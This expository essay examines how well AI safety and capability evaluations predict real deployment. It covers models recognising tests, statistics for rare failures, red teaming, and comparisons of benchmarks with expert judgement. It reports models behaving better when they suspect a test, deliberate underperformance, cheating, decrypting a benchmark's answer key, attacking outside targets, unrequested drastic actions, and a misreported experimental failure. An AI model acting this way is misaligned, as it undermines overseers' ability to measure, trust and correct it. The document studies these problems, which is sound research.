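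Models easily identify most tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues in the tests were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it was no more likely to label them as tests than real ones.

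These figures show what the model can tell when asked. It mentions being evaluated much less often when no one asks. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model may suspect that it is being tested without writing it down.

A short calculation shows what suspicion does to a rate. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then

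measured rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs. If it suspected a test in 5% of those runs, its misbehaviour rate in the others is at most 0.03 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. If it suspected a test in 99% of them, its misbehaviour rate when it suspects nothing could be anything from 0% to 100%. Adding more items with the same obvious signs of being a test would not narrow this range, even if their topics exactly matched those of real use.

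### Which way suspicion pushes the result

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, although models might be expected to behave better when they suspect a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about.

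They then changed what the models were told. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the true purpose of the test changed the results substantially. Naming a false purpose changed them just as clearly in the opposite direction. Orne had similarly found, in one of his studies, that the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could say what the experimenter was looking for. He also suspected that very obvious clues make people try too hard to be honest, which biases the result the other way. So knowing that a subject has recognised the test isn't enough to correct the result.

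The effect also differs between models. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result fits with Hsu and Arnesen's.

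Developers now publish figures on models' awareness of being tested, but these don't always help a reader correct a measured rate. Another blogger, cheema (2026), notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices. Anthropic offered little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, so the 43% gives readers a reason to doubt a measured rate but no way to correct it.

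Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found very little misbehaviour by Astra in some of its tests, such as false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. But references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could think, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model either way.

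Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it misses suspicions that don't appear in a model's reasoning.

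### Why a hard solution survives suspicion

Evaluation awareness distorts estimates of rates more than demonstrations of ability. A model can look well behaved by behaving well only during the test, so its measured rate of misbehavior may be lower than its rate in real use. But to show that it can disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, it has to produce a disproof, and whether Lean accepts that proof doesn't depend on what the model believes about its situation.

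A model can hide an ability by failing on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. Awareness of being tested is therefore another reason why failures don't show inability, but it doesn't cast doubt on real successes.

There is an exception when the model can get access to the answers. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find information that is hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Recognising the test raised the score, but decrypting an answer key takes a different skill from the one BrowseComp is meant to measure.

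Demonstrations of bad behaviour are harder to interpret, as Orne and Holland (1968) showed in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, using Milgram's electric shock experiment. A participant who hears screams while the experimenter calmly takes notes can sensibly conclude that nobody is being hurt. In Holland's version of the experiment, three-quarters of the participants said under careful questioning that they hadn't really believed in the shocks. The figure is less certain because people who have just obeyed such orders have a motive to say so. But those who did see through the deception showed only what people do in experiments, because they trusted the experimenter to keep everyone safe.

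The UK's AI Security Institute ran into the same difficulty with Astra. It gave the model hard security puzzles in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it was right about that, the runs are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had declared parts of a real environment to be simulated and then acted outside their permitted limits. A model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated can therefore still damage real ones when it is wrong.

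### Making invented tests more realistic

Replayed conversations can't replace invented tests, because many dangerous situations rarely appear in the records. Researchers have therefore tried to make invented tests look more like real use.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. They had the first model draft several versions of each move. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts for looking like a test, and the most lifelike draft went into the scenario. To measure realism, they showed a copy of the tested model one test record and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the test record would be chosen half the time.

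| Tested model | Wins for ordinary Petri tests | Wins for refined tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refined tests are better, but every model still identified most of them as tests. For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the software it would have in real use, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools looked realistic. This raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining both methods worked better than using either alone.

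As the scenarios became more realistic, they moved further from what they were meant to test, most of all for GPT-5.5, and the models behaved differently. GPT-5.5's worst results in the ordinary tests came largely from drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took those steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and had nobody to turn to. The realistic scenarios never combined all three conditions, so the behaviour disappeared. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests embedded in routine work, though it had refused them when the harm was stated openly.

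### Who holds the records

The companies that run the products have the best records. Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT conversations as OpenAI can, because the conversations are private. The household-goods company is better placed than most outsiders because it has its own customers' conversations.

Researchers without such access can use public collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one, WildChat, by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People who accepted the offer may not be typical users, and they probably asked their more sensitive questions elsewhere.

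Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three recent models. The resulting forecasts were surprisingly good for data two or three years old. They were off by 2.44-fold on average, compared with 1.75-fold for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent records, and were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Some forecasts were much further off than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that 95% of the WildChat forecasts for five OpenAI models were within about 11-fold of the real rate. A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 2 to 220. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tool results, than for other kinds. This is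 unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning, which graders use to tell a lie from a mistake. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

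WildChat is open to anyone, so it can be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its conversations with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misconduct. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This agreement may mean that everyday chats also reveal the serious misconduct Petri is built to provoke. Sheahan and Carroll also consider another explanation, that both scores mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be biased towards OpenAI's models, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order. The other developers' real rates are private, so outsiders cannot check the forecasts for their models.

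### When people use the new model differently

A replay shows how the new model would answer what people asked the old one. In the lamp conversation, the customer is annoyed because the old assistant gave the wrong return period. A better model would have said 14 days at the start, and the customer would not have objected. The replay therefore contains more annoyed customers than a better model would see in real use. Simulating several turns in a row should help in principle, but Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

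New abilities are a bigger problem. Suppose the company lets its new assistant issue refunds. Some customers will try to talk it into refunds they aren't owed, and the old records contain few such attempts because the old assistant couldn't issue refunds. Replaying more of those records wouldn't help. The four GPT-5 models were fairly similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in a model's abilities. For the refund feature, the company would have to invent test conversations, or offer the feature to a small random group of customers first and count what goes wrong.

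## Rare behaviours and what a clean test result shows

Suppose the household-goods company licenses its assistant to other shops, and customers now use it a million times a day. If the assistant shows a customer someone else's address in one of every 10,000 uses, it does so about 100 times a day. Yet a random sample of 500 uses has a 95% chance of containing no such case, so the company may see a perfect score and conclude that the problem doesn't exist.

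Even much larger samples can miss behaviours that are rare enough. Williams and colleagues could draw on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but they set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 replies. They still consider stress tests crucial for rare risks.

### The rule of three

A clean result does limit how common a failure can be. If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

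(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Uses tested, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
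|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.58% | 5,800 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told surgeons to remember it when they read a report of zero complications or had not yet had a disaster with an operation themselves. A surgeon with 60 uneventful operations can rule out a disaster rate above 5%, but not a rate of 4%.

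People sometimes use the limit as an estimate of the rate, although it isn't one. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule to some side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the limit as a cautious estimate can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose the company's old assistant fails on 2% of questions and a new one passes 100 random questions. The rule puts the upper limit on the new assistant's failure rate at 3%, so a manager who uses that figure to be safe will keep the old assistant. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, there is an 87% chance that the new assistant fails less often.

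### What the limit depends on

The limit applies only to the population that the items came from. The 520 harmful requests in AdvBench are unlike ordinary requests, so refusing them all does not show that a model misbehaves in less than 0.58% of ordinary conversations.

Near-duplicate items weaken the result further. If 500 items are built from 20 templates and results within each template are slightly correlated, the items may be worth only about 147 independent ones. A clean result then puts the limit at about 2% instead of 0.6%. If all the variants of a template always pass or fail together, the company has in effect run only 20 tests, and the limit is about 14%. Kaur cautions that using a reduced item count in the formula is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that describes the clustering directly.

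Independence can also fail in deployment, because an agent that carries its memory or files from one job to the next may repeat an early mistake in later jobs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes such work from its reliability formulas for this reason.

What a clean result shows also depends on how many leaks the grader catches. If it catches only half of the leaked addresses, 30,000 clean results limit the rate of leaks it would catch to 0.01%, but the rate of all leaks could be as high as 0.02%.

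### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group, calculated when a single failure is much stronger evidence than any number of passes. The calculation compares the possibility that the model fails at some rate p with the possibility that it fails half as often. Kaur chose a half because safety reports claim that improvement most often.

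The evidence from a result is again a ratio of probabilities. A clean result on n items favours the safer possibility by

((1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p))<sup>n</sup> to 1

With exactly one failure, two things pull in opposite directions. The riskier model was twice as likely to fail on that item, but it was also less likely to pass all the others. These are the results for 520 items:

| Failure rate of the riskier model | No failures | Exactly one failure |
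|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer model | 6.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer model | 1.8 to 1 for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer model | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier model |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer model | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier model |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.69/n, which is 0.133% for 520 items. Kaur calls this the crossing rate. A clean result is the stronger evidence only when p is above this rate.

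Kaur uses this to answer critics who think safety benchmarks are close to worthless. The answer is partly right, since a clean result is clearly informative about a failure rate of 1%. But the comparison is less striking than it sounds, because above twice the crossing rate, or 0.267%, a clean result and a single failure both favour the safer model. A model that fails 1% of the time would fail about five of the 520 items, so a single failure suggests a lower rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only at rates between 0.133% and 0.267%.

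When failure rates are very low, a clean result is almost no evidence about whether a model is the safer or the riskier of the two, and a single failure at most doubles the odds that it is the riskier one. The limit is a doubling because the safer model is assumed to fail half as often. If it failed a hundredth as often, one failure could multiply the odds by up to 100. One reproduced failure, however rare, practically settles whether the model can produce the harmful reply at all.

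The same formula gives the number of clean, independent items that a developer would need:

| What the clean result should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds 2 to 1 towards the safer model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a model with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Shift the odds 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
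| Shift the odds 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. That is enough for every goal in the 1% column, only the first goal at 0.1%, and none at lower rates.

How far the odds need to shift depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. It should approve the model only if the result shifts the odds to at least 100 to 1 in favour of safety. If it already had good reason to think the model was safe, a smaller shift would be enough.

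Kaur assumes the failure rates instead of measuring them, and also assumes independent items and a fixed grading rule. The conclusion that some rates are too low for any feasible benchmark depends on a ceiling of 100,000 items. That ceiling seems low for chat models with automatic graders, given the number of conversations OpenAI has graded, but it may be high for tests in which an agent works for hours or an expert must read every reply.

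### Attacks that tell models apart

A fixed list of requests is an inefficient way to look for rare failures. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave, changing their approach as they go. Suppose a red team would succeed 90% of the time with a risky model and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. One unsuccessful attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. Kaur calculates that if the riskier model failed on 0.1% of requests, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence.

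A very skilled team's failure to break a model isn't necessarily stronger evidence that the model is acceptable. If the team would break an unacceptable model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 85% of the time, a failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by only 0.15 ÷ 0.10, or 1.5. These percentages are invented. To get real ones, the team would have to attack models whose safety it already knew and count each campaign as a single trial, even if it sent 100 messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones.

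Red-team evidence helps to decide whether a model is acceptable, but it doesn't give a failure rate in deployment, because customers use the model differently from a red team.

### Oversampling the risky situations

A test made up entirely of risky situations can still help to estimate a rate if testers know how common those situations are. Suppose the assistant tends to leak an address when a customer mistypes an order number and the mistyped number belongs to somebody else. The company knows from its records that this happens in 0.1% of uses. It tests 1,000 such cases, drawn at random from the records, and the assistant leaks an address in 50 of them. Their contribution to the overall failure rate is

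0.001 × (50 ÷ 1,000) = 0.00005, or 5 failures per 100,000 uses

A random sample would need about a million uses to contain 50 of these failures. Statisticians can avoid this with stratified oversampling, which means dividing the population into groups and deliberately taking more cases from the groups that matter most. The resulting sample is unrepresentative, but they can correct for that using each group's known share of the population.

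The company can't calculate the failure rate in real use without knowing what share of use involves the tested situation. The same 50 failures would mean 0.5 per 100,000 uses if mistyped numbers made up 0.01% of use, and 50 per 100,000 if they made up 1%. The company can estimate the share to within about 20% by counting these situations in 100,000 past conversations, which should contain about 100 of them. For deliberate attacks, the past share is a poor guide to the future share because attackers repeat whatever works.

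The 5 per 100,000 also leaves out the other 99.9% of uses. If the company tests 3,000 of those and finds no leak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 100 per 100,000 for them. The total could then be from about 5 to 105 per 100,000. Oversampling one group gives a precise figure for that group but doesn't show that the others are safe.

Testers don't always know in advance which situations are risky. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a program to find them. They started with school mathematics templates like those of Mirzadeh and colleagues, each with about 100,000 possible questions. The program tried some questions, noted which values appeared in the failures, chose those values more often in the next round, and repeated this ten times. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures came when two-sevenths of the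 golf balls were blue.

Kim and colleagues then weighted each result by how common its question was in the full set. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, they needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision, but for every other pairing of model and template the reduction was at most about 17-fold. The method works best when failures are concentrated in a few questions. It also revealed differences too small to see in an ordinary score. On one template, two models that were both right more than 99.9% of the time failed at rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. These rates assume that every combination of values in the template is equally common, whereas people ask some questions more often than others.

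### Rare replies to the same request

A model can also fail only rarely when given the same request many times, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With random choices and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74%.

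To avoid so many tries, they made the model less safe by altering its internal activity and sampled replies from the altered version. They then weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of replying harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. So even an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask in their own words.

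The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe version in varying proportions and extrapolate the trend in failure rates back to the original. A commenter on their post imagined a model that calls users a "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and a "numbskull" once in a million, while its unsafe version nearly always says "numbskull". The trend would capture only the rarer insult, so the estimate would be about ten times too low.

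Weighted sampling has a similar weakness, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. If the altered model rarely produces some of the original's failures, the few that appear get very large weights and make the estimate unstable. Methods that search for risky inputs can miss them altogether. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one such method often finds no trigger for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero, which is easy to mistake for safety. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and put more of their sampling into unfinished replies that seem likely to end in failure.

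A precise probability may also describe an entirely artificial population of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of words and estimate how often these make a model produce extremely long replies. They state that the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how common such replies are in deployment.

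### Forecasting from near misses

All these methods need some failures to count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures from a test that had none. For each prompt they measured the probability that the model would misbehave, even if it was one in a million. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts.

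If the highest probability among n prompts is 10<sup>−z</sup>, the method assumes that z shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate that factor by fitting a straight line, on a suitable scale, to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Here is an invented example in which z shrinks by a third each time:

| Prompts | z | Highest probability of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
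| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

The first two rows come from the test, and the last two are forecasts. The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

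Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests, written by a language model, for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast what share of prompts would exceed a given danger level, and were typically off by a factor of about six or seven.

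A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean score on 900 prompts would have given no forecast at all. The tests were easier than real deployment in some ways, though. In most tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because measuring the probability of any harmful reply would have taken far more computing. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same collection.

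Angell and colleagues removed the first limitation by using their own estimates for any harmful reply. They used 30% of their paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, which makes the test easier than predicting the worst of next month's conversations.

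Real prompts gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used WildChat messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

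Their analysis explains how forecasts can be too low even though random noise tends to make them too high. The forecast line reflects only the kinds of prompt in the test. If one prompt in 100 million belongs to a much more dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about 100. When the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecasting method based only on the common ones can predict failures on the rare ones.

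Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model until its riskiest replies follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where the model had to protect a password, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. They have tried this method only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

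They prefer forecasting to oversampling partly because provoking many severe failures may be dangerous. The risk is small for an assistant that leaks invented addresses in a test, but much greater for an agent with access to real systems. The household-goods company can add the missing kind of prompt to its test if someone there thinks of it.

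## How closely artificial results have matched real ones

Researchers can check whether an artificial result holds in real conditions by measuring the same thing in both settings. Psychologists have done this much more often than AI researchers, because they have decades of studies of the same topics inside and outside the laboratory.

### Laboratory and field effects in psychology

In 1999, the psychologists Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman collected 38 pairs of effects from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Each pair consisted of the average effect in laboratory studies and the average effect in field studies of the same question, such as whether anonymity makes people more aggressive.

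They expressed every effect as d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. If one group averages 6, another averages 5 and the standard deviation is 2, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. These are six of the 38 pairs:

| Effect | d in the laboratory | d in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity increases aggression | 0.57 | 0.44 |
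| Weapons increase aggression | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Media violence increases aggression | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Competitive, impatient ("Type A") people are more aggressive | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Flattery and similar tactics improve evaluations | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| Men help more than women | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The correlation between laboratory and field effects was .73, which is high for psychology. Anderson and his colleagues concluded that laboratory research had produced truths, not trivialities. Yet the effect of media violence was half as large in the field as in the laboratory, and the difference between men and women in helping was reversed. Six of the 38 effects clearly changed sign, although in four of those the laboratory effect, the field effect or both were below 0.1 in absolute value.

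The correlation can be high despite such errors because it measures only how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope. If four laboratory effects were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the matching field effects were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though every laboratory effect was twice the real one. In the actual data, the errors went in both directions. The average field effect was only slightly smaller than the average laboratory effect, but the median gap within a pair was about 0.2, as large as a "small" effect.

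The correlation also depends on which direction of each effect researchers count as positive, and that choice is arbitrary. For example, they can calculate a sex difference as men minus women or as women minus men. Mixing positive and negative effects spreads the numbers out, which tends to raise the correlation. If every effect is counted as positive in the direction it took in the laboratory, the correlation across the same 38 pairs is noticeably lower.

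Anderson and his colleagues pointed out that their choice of topics also helped the laboratory and real-world results match. Researchers do a meta-analysis only after a topic has been studied many times, and they mostly keep studying effects that keep appearing. Pooling also averages out the quirks of single studies. The laboratory figure for media violence, for example, combines 586 samples. A single new experiment or benchmark will probably match real-world results less closely.

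Two common features of experiments explain some of the mismatches and would help to predict others. Experimenters hold most things constant so that the factor they manipulate stands out, which can make its effect look larger than it is in daily life. They also often study students, who are more alike than people in general, so differences in personality look less important than they are. The figures for media violence fit the first explanation, and those for Type A people fit the second.

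Gregory Mitchell repeated the comparison in 2012 with 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was again about .7, but it was .89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and only .53 in social psychology. About 14% of effects changed sign between laboratory and field, including about a quarter of those in social psychology and about 3% of those in industrial and organisational psychology. Large laboratory effects held up better in the field than small and medium ones.

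The overall figure of .7 is therefore an average over a mix of fields. Studies of job performance raise it, so it is too high for a social psychologist to quote in defence of a new experiment. AI researchers have far fewer than 217 pairs, but they do have some direct comparisons between benchmark scores and the judgement of people who do the same work for a living.

### Code that passes the tests

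SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and writes a patch, or change to the code, and automated tests check whether the patch works. In a real project, one of the project's maintainers also has to read the patch and decide whether to accept it.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the tests.

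Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with decisions made years earlier. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have made it into the project. Which figure is better depends on why the maintainers turned down a third of the human patches. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that those patches were good enough, and that the maintainers would turn down good patches from a model just as often. The assumption seems reasonable, since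 the maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average.

The gap came from the grader rather than the problems, which were real. Tests check whether the code does certain things, while maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break other code. They rejected many patches for poor style, but some for breaking other code or not solving the problem. A more representative set of problems would not have revealed these faults if the same program had graded the patches.

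The choice of grader can also affect comparisons between models. GPT-5's patches had substantially more code quality problems than the Claude models' patches, and a buyer who looks only at test results won't notice the difference.

An automatic grader can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the people who wrote these projects' tests were checking one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. To look for this error, METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed, and they would have accepted a patch for only one of the 27 problems involved. This suggests that the error is rare in SWE-bench Verified, but its makers had screened out many unfair tests, so the error may be more common in benchmarks that nobody has screened.

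Simply subtracting 24 points from other coding scores would be a mistake. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the rejected patches. The problems were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines of code on average, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model tested dates from late 2025. METR did find signs that acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant without GPT-5, which had not been the leading model at its release.

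### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI, the research group that combines about 40 benchmarks into one capability score, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It got one attempt at each task, without human help.

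In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch staff graded the models' outputs against requirements they would also apply to a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output, and the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one task, Astra planned a small experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

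Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*), but Astra was 17 points behind Fable on Epoch's own work.

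| Model | Epoch's benchmark index | Average score on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds were equally hard, Astra gained about five points on the index and none at work, while Fable gained eight on the index and 17 at work. The index was of some use, because the model with the highest score at work was also one of the two best on the index. But it did not show which of those two was better at work, which an employer choosing between them would have wanted to know.

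The work test also has limits. In October it had 11 tasks, so each counted for about 9 points of the average. If one model met every requirement on two tasks and another met none, those tasks alone would produce a gap of about 18 points. The tasks also come from a single research organisation. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate it. Removing it makes sense for tracking what models can't yet do, but the average then describes the tasks that remain difficult, not all of Epoch's work.

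OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of US jobs, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. That contrast is weak evidence against the benchmark, because companies may be slow to adopt a tool that works.

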